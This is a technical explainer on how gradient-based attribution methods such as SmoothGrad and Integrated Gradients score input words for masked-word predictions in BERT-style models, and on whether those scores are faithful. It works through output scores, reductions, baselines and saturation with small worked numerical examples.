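# Faithfulness of gradient-based attribution methods for masked language models

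## Masked word prediction and what a faithful explanation of it would be

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. Given the sentence "The woman said that [MASK] was tired", where [MASK] stands for the hidden word, BERT returns a score for every entry in its vocabulary, normally with "she" near the top. An attribution is a set of scores for the other words in the sentence, meant to show how much each of them mattered for that prediction. Gradient-based attribution methods compute these scores from derivatives, which measure how the output changes when the input changes very slightly. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the derivatives over many noisy copies of the sentence.

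Such scores are easy to compute but hard to check. Most English speakers would expect "woman" to matter most here, so a heat map that highlights "woman" looks right even if the model didn't use the word. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. Following one prediction through the network helps show what that could mean for a masked word.

### From a sentence to a score

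*BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and adds a special token at each end. Each token then becomes an embedding, which is the sum of three vectors of numbers learned in training: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. The starting vector at the masked position therefore encodes only that there is a blank in sixth place, and it is the same vector as in "The man said that [MASK] was tired". Whatever makes the model favour "she" in one sentence and "he" in the other must come from the other positions.

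It arrives through the layers, of which BERT has 12 in its base version and 24 in its large one. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write out what a layer does to the vector at each position. Leaving aside some normalisation steps, it is an addition:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

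The attention update computes, for each position, an attention weight for every position in the sentence. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the update is a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions. Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel. The feed-forward update works on each position separately, so information about "woman" can reach the blank only through attention. Geva and colleagues worked with GPT-2 and GPT-J, left-to-right models in which a position cannot use later ones. BERT has the same kind of layers without that restriction, so "was tired" can also affect the prediction. Information can also reach the blank indirectly. The vector at "said" may take in information from "woman" in an early layer and pass it to the blank in a later one, which is one reason why a large attention weight does not by itself show that a word was used.

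After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at the masked position, h, with a learned vector w for each candidate word. The result is the candidate's logit, its raw score:

logit(she) = h · w(she)

A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for every candidate, so the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 2 makes "she" about 7.4 times as probable as "he". This difference, called the contrastive score, is often more useful to explain than the logit of "she" alone, because much of what raises that logit, such as evidence that the blank needs a pronoun, also raises the logit of "he".

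The cue word is "woman", which carries the information needed to choose between the two pronouns. It does not force the choice, since "The woman said that he was tired" is also grammatical. In "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table", however, the cue word "keys" grammatically requires "are" rather than "is". The singular noun "cabinet" is a distractor, a context word that favors the wrong answer.

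### How the models learn, and where people use them

Devlin and colleagues trained the model to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens in each sequence. They replaced a chosen token with [MASK] 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and left it unchanged the remaining 10%. They did not always use [MASK] because it never occurs in the ordinary text the model later processes, and they wanted to reduce this mismatch. Later developers have changed this procedure in different ways, and the differences matter when explaining a model by masking its input.

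| Model | Year | Parameters | Share of tokens chosen for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 110 or 340 million | 15% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 125 or 355 million | 15% |
| ModernBERT | 2024 | 149 or 395 million | 30% |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | 250 million | 20%, always replaced by [MASK] |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | 150 or 380 million | 5% in some sequences, 50% in others |
| iLLaDA | 2026 | 8 billion | a random share between 0 and 100% |

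All but the last are encoders, models that mainly produce vector representations of text rather than new text. They take little compute to run and do much of the routine work around larger language models. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024), which introduced ModernBERT, lists semantic search, classification, toxic prompt detection and query routing among their uses. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) adds training data filtering and reward modelling, which is the scoring of outputs for reinforcement learning. The older models are still in use. *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier et al., 2025) reports more than 110 million combined downloads of BERT and RoBERTa from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

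Two design changes in the newer encoders affect attribution. In ModernBERT, all tokens can attend to each other only in every third layer, while the other layers use a sliding window of 128 tokens. This makes no difference to a seven-word sentence, but in a long document, information from a distant cue word can reach the blank only through the global layers or through intermediate tokens. UltraBERT has a separate prediction head for each of its two masking rates, so the logit of "she" depends on which head one reads. It uses two rates because Park and colleagues found that low rates favour classification and high rates favour retrieval.

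In these uses, however, an encoder, such as one in a search engine or a toxicity filter, usually does not predict masked words. Its developers have fine-tuned it to output a class label or a document vector, so an attribution for a masked word explains the pretraining task rather than the decision that users see.

Most diffusion language models don't have this gap, because they write text by filling in masks, so every word of their output is first predicted at a masked position. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a masked diffusion model as a bidirectional transformer that learns, as BERT does, to predict the original tokens at masked positions. To generate an answer, iLLaDA, which Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, appends a block of masks to the prompt, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions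 with the highest confidence, leaves the others masked and repeats. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters by converting a left-to-right model.

Some diffusion models have no masked position to explain. The model in Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), for example, starts from random tokens, although Google DeepMind traces both masking and random replacement back to BERT's training recipe. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes masked diffusion as the dominant variety but found rivals competitive at 1.7 billion parameters.

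### Three things "mattered" can mean

Someone who asks which word drove the choice of "she" could be asking about sensitivity, contribution or removal.

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how fast the score changes as one nudges the embedding of "woman". The nudge is infinitesimal, and the nudged vector does not correspond to any actual word.

A word's contribution is its share of the score, and the shares add up to the whole score. There is generally no unique way to divide the score among the words, and the result depends on the choice of zero point.

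One can test the effect of "woman" by masking it or swapping it for another word, running the model again and comparing the results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines input attribution this way, as the logit on the full sentence minus the logit with the word replaced by a stand-in for absence. The result depends on the replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "she" leads "he" by 4 in the original sentence and by 1 when "woman" is masked, but trails by 3 when "man" takes its place. Masking "woman" then reduces the lead by 4 − 1 = 3, while swapping it for "man" reduces the lead by 4 + 3 = 7. The lead of 1 that remains after masking is not due to "woman". It might come from "tired", or from a general tendency to favour "she" in sentences of this shape.

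If the score were a weighted sum of the numbers in the embeddings, the three notions would nearly coincide. The derivative would be the weights, and the weights times the embedding would give both the word's share of the total and the drop in the score from setting its embedding to zero. Transformers are not linear, and the notions differ for many sentences. In "The woman said that her head hurt and that [MASK] was tired", both "woman" and "her" point to "she". Masking either one may change little because the other is still there, but if both are masked, "she" loses most of its lead. The removal test therefore gives neither word much importance on its own, while a method that divides up the total has to credit at least one of them. Both answers can be correct, so people who disagree about which attribution is right may be answering different questions.

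### Faithful is not the same as plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. It can have one property without the other. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

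Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better user performance with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

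Labels of the correct answer are suspect for the same reason. If a model gives "she" a high score in the running sentence and an equally high score after "The man said that", it is not using the cue word. A faithful attribution would then give "woman" little weight, and a test that rewards highlighting "woman" would mark it as a failure. Sentences with a known cue can still be useful for testing, but only with separate evidence that the model uses the cue.

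Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that, on similar inputs, a model reasons similarly if and only if it gives similar outputs. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps depend on the third assumption, which does not hold for the sentence with "woman" and "her". The first assumption is also doubtful. Madsen and colleagues point to work showing that models with the same accuracy can differ arbitrarily in their internals and yield contradictory attributions for the same input.

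Jacovi and Goldberg expected that researchers would always be able to find inputs on which a given method fails, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They thought collecting more of these counterexamples was unproductive, and asked for a graded notion of faithfulness that could show whether a method is faithful enough for a certain model and task, or for a certain region of inputs. For masked words, a good result for pronouns in BERT would then not automatically carry over to verb agreement in RoBERTa.

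### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues turned the idea into something one can compute. In their definition an attribution is faithful with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions (masking single words, for example) and a tolerance, and it has to meet two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict what the interventions do:

| measured change in logit − predicted change in logit | ≤ tolerance

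The measurement is valid only if the model was trained on such altered inputs. Otherwise, the measured change may reflect only how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

The same test applies to the contrastive score. In the invented example, masking "woman" lowered the lead of "she" by 3 logits. With a tolerance of 0.5, an attribution of 2.8 passes and an attribution of 1 fails. Many gradient scores are not in logits, so for those we can test only whether they rank the words in the right order.

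Masked language models have an advantage in validity. A left-to-right model offers no obvious way to remove a word, and Madsen and colleagues count zero vectors and random tokens among the common substitutes that make a model extrapolate. BERT, however, was trained throughout on text containing [MASK] and some random tokens. If each token independently has a 12% chance of becoming [MASK] (80% of 15%), about one in five seven-token stretches contains at least two masks, so inputs like "The [MASK] said that [MASK] was tired" are familiar to BERT. Only about four in ten million such stretches would be entirely masked, so tests that mask nearly the whole sentence are hard to justify for BERT. They are much easier to justify for iLLaDA, whose random masking share leaves one in eight seven-token stretches entirely masked. A fine-tuned encoder may lose some of this advantage, because fine-tuning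 on ordinary text includes no masks.

A method can satisfy this definition for some interventions and fail it for others, so a result means little without knowing which interventions it covers. A method that masks each word in turn and reports the change satisfies agreement perfectly for single-word masking, because it has measured the changes it is supposed to predict. Its scores would still fail for pairs. In the sentence with "woman" and "her", masking either word alone has almost no effect, but masking both makes the prediction collapse, and adding the two scores would not predict this. Madsen and colleagues belong to Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be interpretable, and their definition supports the case for such models over explanations added afterwards.

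They hold that gradient methods do not guarantee agreement, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while people want to know the effect of removing a whole word. They accept that a method applied after training can succeed in principle, and a gradient would be a good proxy wherever the model is close to linear between "woman" and [MASK]. Whether BERT is that close to linear there has to be measured.

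## How to compute a gradient attribution for a masked word

To compute a gradient attribution, one picks a number that represents the prediction, differentiates it with respect to every input embedding, reduces each resulting vector to a single score, and merges the scores of tokens that belong to the same word. Each of these four steps involves a choice that can change which word scores highest. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested 16 versions of just three gradient methods on text classifiers.

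*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early open-source toolkit for computing attributions for masked words. One demonstration used the sentence "The [MASK] rushed to the emergency room to see her patient." BERT's top predictions were "nurse" (47.1%), "woman" (16.4%) and "doctor" (10.0%). The attribution map highlighted "her" and "emergency", and Wallace and colleagues concluded that BERT used these two words to predict "nurse". A different output score or reduction might have highlighted other words.

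### Choosing the output score

The simplest candidates are the logit of the predicted word, its probability, and the logarithm of that probability. AllenNLP Interpret differentiates the loss on the model's own top prediction, which for a masked word is minus the log-probability. The gradient of the log-probability is

gradient of log p(nurse) = gradient of logit(nurse) − Σ p(v) × gradient of logit(v)

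where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The subtracted term is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The log-probability therefore already compares "nurse" with everything else BERT considered likely, whereas the logit on its own involves no comparison.

The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by p(nurse). For a single gradient, this factor is the same for every word in the sentence, so probability and log-probability rank the words identically. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients combine gradients from many points, where p(nurse) varies, so the two scores can rank the words differently.

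Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argued that none of these scores suits a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Predicting one word involves its part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and a single attribution map mixes the evidence for all of them. They gave GPT-2, a left-to-right model, the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gave the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because a verb after it takes the "-ing" form, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

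Their remedy was to differentiate the contrastive score:

f = logit(target) − logit(foil)

The target is the word to explain and the foil is the alternative. The gradient of f is the gradient of the target's logit minus that of the foil's, so evidence that raises both logits equally cancels out. The map for "barking" highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

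Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps help people predict a model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gain is small, and as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, better guesses by users do not show that a map is faithful. The cancellation is a stronger argument for the contrastive score because it follows from the algebra and holds for both BERT and GPT-2.

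The attribution depends on the choice of foil. In the hospital sentence, one would expect the logit difference between "nurse" and "doctor" to depend largely on "her", and the difference between "nurse" and "woman" to depend more on "emergency" and "patient". The loss mixes these comparisons in proportions set by BERT's probabilities. Each candidate has to be a single token, because a masked position has no single logit for a word that the vocabulary splits into pieces.

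*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of score for larger models. It subtracts the log-probability of an undesirable answer from that of a desirable one to find the input tokens that push a model towards either answer. For single-token answers, this difference is the contrastive score.

### Taking the gradient

Let x_i be the embedding of the token at position i, and let f be the chosen score at the masked position. The vanilla gradient is

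g_i = ∂f / ∂x_i

The gradient of f with respect to x_i has as many components as the embedding, 768 in the base version of BERT. Each component is the rate at which f changes as the corresponding component of x_i increases. One forward pass and one backward pass produce the gradients for all positions, whereas masking each word in turn requires one forward pass per word. If a sentence has two blanks, each needs its own backward pass, and the other blank counts as part of the context.

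The value of gradient × input depends on where in the network x_i is read. The gradient with respect to the token embedding in BERT's input is the same as the gradient with respect to the full sum of token, position and segment embeddings, but multiplying each by its own input gives different results. Before the first layer, BERT subtracts the mean from this sum and rescales the result to a standard size, so doubling or halving the sum leaves the prediction practically unchanged. The gradient is therefore nearly perpendicular to the sum, and gradient × input is practically zero for every token, even important ones. Using the token embedding alone, or the vector after rescaling, avoids this.

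### Reducing a vector to one score

A heat map needs one number per token. The usual choices are a norm, which measures the length of the gradient, and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, which defines gradient × input:

norm score = ‖g_i‖

gradient × input = g_i · x_i

Suppose embeddings had only two components, and "woman" had the embedding (1, −2) and the gradient (0.5, 0.3). The reductions in the literature would then give these scores:

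| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.5 + 0.3 | 0.8 |
| L2 norm | √(0.25 + 0.09) | 0.58 |
| Mean of the components | (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squares | 0.25 + 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) | −0.1 |
| Sum of squared products | 0.5² + (−0.6)² | 0.61 |

Suppose another word, "tired", has the embedding (3, 2) and the gradient (0.1, 0.1). The gradient's L2 norm is 0.14, and its dot product with the embedding is 0.5. "Woman" matters about four times as much as "tired" by the L2 norm, but by the dot product it is nearly irrelevant and "tired" matters most. Bastings and colleagues give a real example from a BERT sentiment classifier, in which the token "eastwood" in a film review received the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient × input.

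Both reductions can be correct because they measure different things. The L2 norm is the rate at which f changes when the embedding moves in the steepest direction, which need not lead towards any real word. The dot product is a linear estimate of how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Here it predicts that f would rise by 0.1.

One can also aim the estimate at the effect of masking by subtracting the embedding of [MASK] first:

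predicted fall in f when masking token i = g_i · (x_i − m)

where m is the embedding of [MASK]. If m were (0.2, −1), the difference would be (0.8, −1) and the estimate 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The same gradient then predicts that masking "woman" would lower the score. This version is in the units of the score, so it can be compared directly with the measured effect of masking, as Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition requires.

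Methods with the same name can use different reductions. AllenNLP Interpret takes the L2 norm for the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses the dot product for all three. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called gradient × input that multiplies component by component and then sums the squares. In the example, this gives 0.61, while the usual definition gives −0.1.

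The dot product, unlike the norm, has a sign. With the contrastive score "are" minus "is" in "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table", a positive attribution means that a word favours "are", and a negative one means that it favours "is". If BERT used both nouns in the expected way, "keys" would be positive and "cabinet", the distractor, would be negative. Absolute values would put both near the top and hide their opposite effects, but they are still reasonable for finding only which words had any influence. Software that differentiates the loss reverses the signs, because the loss falls as the probability of the target word rises, so one has to flip them before reading positive attributions as support.

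### Merging the pieces of a word

BERT splits rare words into several tokens, and each token gets its own score. In a film review from *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), Integrated Gradients placed the "gr" in "greasiest" among the most important fifth of the tokens, while Enguehard's method placed the "ea" there. Judging the importance of "greasiest" requires one score for the whole word.

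For dot products and Integrated Gradients, the natural way to score a word split into several pieces is to add the pieces' scores. The linear estimate of the effect of removing all the pieces together is the sum of the estimates for each piece, and adding them preserves the total over the sentence. For L2 norms, the equivalent is to join the pieces' gradients into one long vector and take its norm. If three pieces have norms of 0.3, 0.4 and 0, the joint norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Adding the norms would give 0.7, averaging them 0.23 and taking the largest 0.4. Averaging ranks long words lower and adding norms ranks them higher, which matters when the cue word is a rare name and its competitors are short common words.

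### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the observation that gradient maps for images look noisy. They moved an image by an amount too small to see and found that the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply, although the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout. A gradient at one exact point might therefore reflect a meaningless local wiggle. They proposed averaging the gradients at n noisy copies of the input:

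SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh draw of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For text, one adds the noise to the embeddings. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds it there instead of to the one-hot vectors, which mark which word is present, to introduce more randomness for each word. AllenNLP Interpret also adds small noise to every embedding.

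With many samples, SmoothGrad has a simple meaning. Let f_σ(x) be the average score over all noisy versions of the sentence. This is the original score blurred by the noise, much as a photo editor blurs an image by averaging nearby pixels. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

expected value of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇ (expected value of f(x + ε)) = ∇f_σ(x)

Wang et al. (2020) state this result for any noise level σ in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. SmoothGrad is thus the ordinary gradient of a blurred score, and it is informative about BERT's prediction to the extent that the blurred score behaves like the real one around the sentence.

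A function of one variable shows how SmoothGrad blurs a gradient. Let f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6 although the overall trend has a slope of 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 multiplies the ripple by e^(−12.5), or about four millionths, and leaves a slope of almost exactly 1. With σ = 0.01, the factor is 0.88, so the slope still swings between about −3.4 and 5.4. The larger noise removes the ripple whether it was an accident or part of what one wanted to explain, and this is an improvement only if it was an accident.

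The noise level therefore determines the value that SmoothGrad approaches, and taking more samples only tends to bring the average closer to it. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, if the gradients are bounded, enough samples bring the average as close as one likes to its expected value with any chosen probability below 1. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the ripple example with σ = 0.1, 50 samples give a slope of 1 with a typical error of 0.5, and 1,000 samples reduce the error to about 0.11. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples, but they were judging images by eye. For a ranking of words, a better check is to repeat the calculation with new random numbers and see whether the order changes.

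"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" gives advice on noise levels that transfers badly to text. It reports that a σ of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values gave good pictures, though the best level varied between images. An embedding has no such fixed range. If one used the range of its 768 components instead, and these were normally distributed around zero, the range would be about 6.3 times their standard deviation, and 10–20% noise would be roughly 0.6 to 1.3 times as long as the embedding itself. Papers should therefore report σ as a fraction of the typical embedding length, because readers can't tell from a bare value such as 0.1 how large the noise is relative to the embedding.

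Even for images, some of the noise that SmoothGrad adds pushes pixels outside the permitted range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples and estimates that share at up to 12.6%. Text has no permitted range around a word, because the only real inputs are token vectors, so practically every noisy copy is an input that did not appear in BERT's training.

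More noise makes the maps steadier. Wang and colleagues show that, if the score is bounded, the maximum difference between SmoothGrad maps for neighbouring inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². This steadiness is not evidence of faithfulness, since a sufficiently blurred score barely depends on the sentence.

Programs often disagree because they take norms and averages in different orders. If two noisy copies give the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is zero and so is its norm. Taking the norms first and then averaging gives 1. Only averaging first yields the gradient of the blurred score. Taking the norms first measures how strongly the score changes around nearby points, even if the gradients there point in opposite directions. With the dot product, the order makes no difference as long as one multiplies every gradient by the original embedding rather than the noisy one.

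### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted scores that divide up the prediction exactly. They also wanted to avoid a failure of plain gradients, which can be close to zero for an important word once the score has levelled off. Their method compares the input with a baseline b that stands for missing information. One moves from b to x in a straight line, collects the gradients on the way, and multiplies their average by the distance travelled. For component j of token i:

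IG_ij = (x_ij − b_ij) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_ij dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real sentence. Adding the components gives one signed score per token, and the scores of all tokens satisfy

Σ IG_i = f(x) − f(b)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It no longer holds if you take a norm or a sum of squares instead of the plain sum, so the total of the scores in AllenNLP Interpret's Integrated Gradients maps has no particular meaning.

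Consider a toy model with two inputs and the score f = x₁ × x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the score is 6. Gradient × input assigns 2 × 3 = 6 to the first input and 3 × 2 = 6 to the second, so the attributions add up to twice the score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns 3 to each input, so the attributions add up to the score. Changing the baseline to (1, 0) changes the attributions to 1.5 and 4.5. The score at this baseline is also 0 and the attributions still add up to 6, so both results satisfy completeness even though they divide the total differently.

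A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m steps. Sundararajan and colleagues evaluated the gradient at the end of each step and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. In the toy model with the zero baseline, 20 steps give each input a score of 3.15, for a total of 6.3, which is 5% too high. Five steps give a total of 7.2. Evaluating the gradient in the middle of each step gives this model's correct total of exactly 6 with any number of steps. The sum is usually not exact for real networks, so one should compare the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(b) and add steps if they differ.

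A correct total does not guarantee a better ranking. When Enguehard explained a BERT sentiment classifier with Integrated Gradients, increasing the steps from 50 to 250 reduced the gap in the total from 0.304 to 0.055. Comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted probability after removing the highest-scored fifth of the words, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. Nguyen and colleagues, who needed only the three strongest tokens in each direction, used five steps on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

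### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero. For text, they used all-zero embeddings. They acknowledged that a zero vector is not a valid word, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, also lists padding tokens, [MASK], average embeddings and random text as options, and advises readers to justify their choice.

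In BERT, a zero baseline has a further drawback if it replaces the whole input vector, including the position part. BERT rescales this vector, so every point on the line from zero to the input gives practically the same prediction, except in a tiny stretch next to zero. Nearly all of the change in f happens there, and evenly spaced steps miss it. The completeness check would reveal the problem. Changing only the token part and leaving the position and segment parts as they are fixes it.

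For a masked language model, [MASK] is the more natural choice. Madsen and colleagues say that training on masks gives the model a learned representation of "no information at this position". Enguehard argues against [PAD], the token that fills up short sentences, because the model never learns an embedding for it. The [PAD] embedding might therefore happen to lie close to some words and far from others, whereas [MASK] has stood in for all kinds of words and should ideally be equally close to all of them. One can check this for a particular model by measuring the distances.

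Enguehard's results on sentiment classifiers support the choice for Integrated Gradients. For BERT on SST2, a set of short film reviews, comprehensiveness was as follows, with higher values better:

| Method | [PAD] baseline | [MASK] baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (uses no baseline) | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.287 |
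| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Gradient × input, in the first row, serves as a control. It has no baseline and its result did not change, so the improvement in the second row comes from the baseline rather than from a difference in the test. The same pattern holds for BERT on two other sets of film reviews. However, these models predict sentiment, and Enguehard did not test masked word prediction.

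If the baseline b masks every word, f(b) may be unreliable because such inputs were rare in BERT's training. The contrastive score f(b) may also be far from zero. Suppose BERT scores "he" 1 logit above "she" when every context word is masked, and "she" 4 logits above "he" in the real sentence. Integrated Gradients then divides a difference of 5 among the words. It doesn't attribute the initial 1-logit difference to any word, so readers will see that difference only if the report gives f(b) alongside the attribution map.

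### Special tokens and the blank itself

[CLS] and [SEP], the special tokens at the start and end of BERT's input, receive gradients like any other token. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues left the start and end markers unchanged in the baseline and set all other embeddings to zero. Doing the same with [CLS] and [SEP] makes their difference from the baseline zero, so their scores are also zero and the real words still account for all of f(x) − f(b).

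The blank's embedding is the same whether BERT predicts "she" or "he", so it cannot explain the choice between them. Its gradient can still be large, because the blank's starting vector feeds directly into the final vector that BERT uses to make its prediction. In Integrated Gradients, the blank's score is automatically zero with a [MASK] baseline, but with a zero baseline the blank can receive part of the total attribution. If scores are computed with a norm, the blank can have the highest score.

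For methods without a baseline, it makes sense to exclude the three special tokens ([CLS], [SEP] and [MASK]) from the ranking before rescaling the scores, and to report how much of the total score they received. "The woman said that [MASK] was tired" has nine tokens, of which six are context words. If the special tokens receive half of the total score, excluding them raises a word's share from 20% to 40%. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same word even if their gradients are identical.

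### Variants built for word embeddings

The straight line in Integrated Gradients passes through points that don't correspond to words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argued that a model's gradients at such points may not reflect how it processes real text. Their method replaces the line with a path that stays closer to words. Starting from the word to explain, it selects a suitable neighbouring word in embedding space and adjusts that word's embedding so that every component moves steadily towards the baseline. It repeats this until the path has enough points.

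On BERT with SST2, this reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest real word from 0.302 to 0.249 or 0.173, depending on the rule for picking neighbours. Sanyal and Ren report that their method beat the alternatives in eight of nine combinations of model and data, all of them sentiment classification with a [PAD] baseline. In Enguehard's results, the discretized path also beats the straight one with [PAD], by 0.292 to 0.235, but loses with [MASK], by 0.287 to 0.345, so the straight path improved more from switching the baseline to [MASK] than from being discretized. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) later proposed another non-linear path in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* and report that it outperformed existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

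Enguehard saw a different problem with the straight line, which moves all words at once. At the halfway point every word is half missing, and the sentence's meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore moves one word at a time between [MASK] and its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. The baseline for "woman" is then "The [MASK] said that [MASK] was tired", the kind of input BERT was trained on. Each word needs its own path, so a 25-word sentence takes 25 times as much computation at the same number of steps. Enguehard found that ten steps per word still beat ordinary Integrated Gradients with a similar total amount of computation.

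There is a cheaper way to get nearly the same scores. Completeness holds for each word separately, so the components for "woman" add up to

f(x) − f(x with "woman" masked)

before the final rescaling, which divides all words by the same number. This is exactly what one obtains by masking "woman" and running the model again, with no gradients at all. With enough steps, Sequential Integrated Gradients ranks words in the same order as masking them one by one, which takes a single forward pass per word. Its strong results on comprehensiveness are then less surprising, since that test also removes words. It also inherits the weakness of single-word masking: in the sentence with both "woman" and "her", it can give both words a low score, while ordinary Integrated Gradients still has to distribute the full difference between the sentence and its baseline.

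## Why gradient scores can miss the words that matter

A gradient score can be correct as a derivative and still rank a filler word above the cue word. This is easier to see in small invented functions than in BERT, because readers can check every number by hand.

### Saturation

Take a score that depends on two inputs:

f = tanh(x₁) + 0.1 × x₂

Suppose the score is tanh(x₁) + 0.1x₂, where x₁ = 3 represents the cue and x₂ = 1 represents a filler word. The score is then 0.995 + 0.1 = 1.095. Setting the cue to zero lowers the score by 0.995, while setting the filler to zero lowers it by only 0.1. But tanh rises steeply near zero and then levels off just below 1, so its slope at x₁ = 3 is only 0.0099. Gradient × input therefore gives the cue 3 × 0.0099 = 0.03 and the filler 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, wrongly ranking the filler above the cue.

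| Method | Cue | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the input to zero | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad × input, noise 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad × input, noise 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.995 | 0.10 |

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists saturation and locally fluctuating gradients as the two problems that led to SmoothGrad. Whether SmoothGrad solves saturation depends on the noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.15, nearly all noisy copies of the cue lie between 2.5 and 3.5, where the curve is flat. With a standard deviation of 1, enough copies reach the steep part to raise the cue's score above the filler's, and the order flips slightly above 0.8. For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10–20% of the input range. If the cue could range from 0 to 3, that would be a standard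 deviation of 0.3 to 0.6, and even at 0.6 the cue scores only 0.06.

Adding more noise raises the cue's score to a peak of about 0.48, when the noise is nearly as large as the cue itself. Beyond that, the score falls because many copies overshoot the steep part. The SmoothGrad score therefore never reaches more than half of the cue's effect in this example. Integrated Gradients gives the full 0.995 because its path from zero to 3 covers the whole rise.

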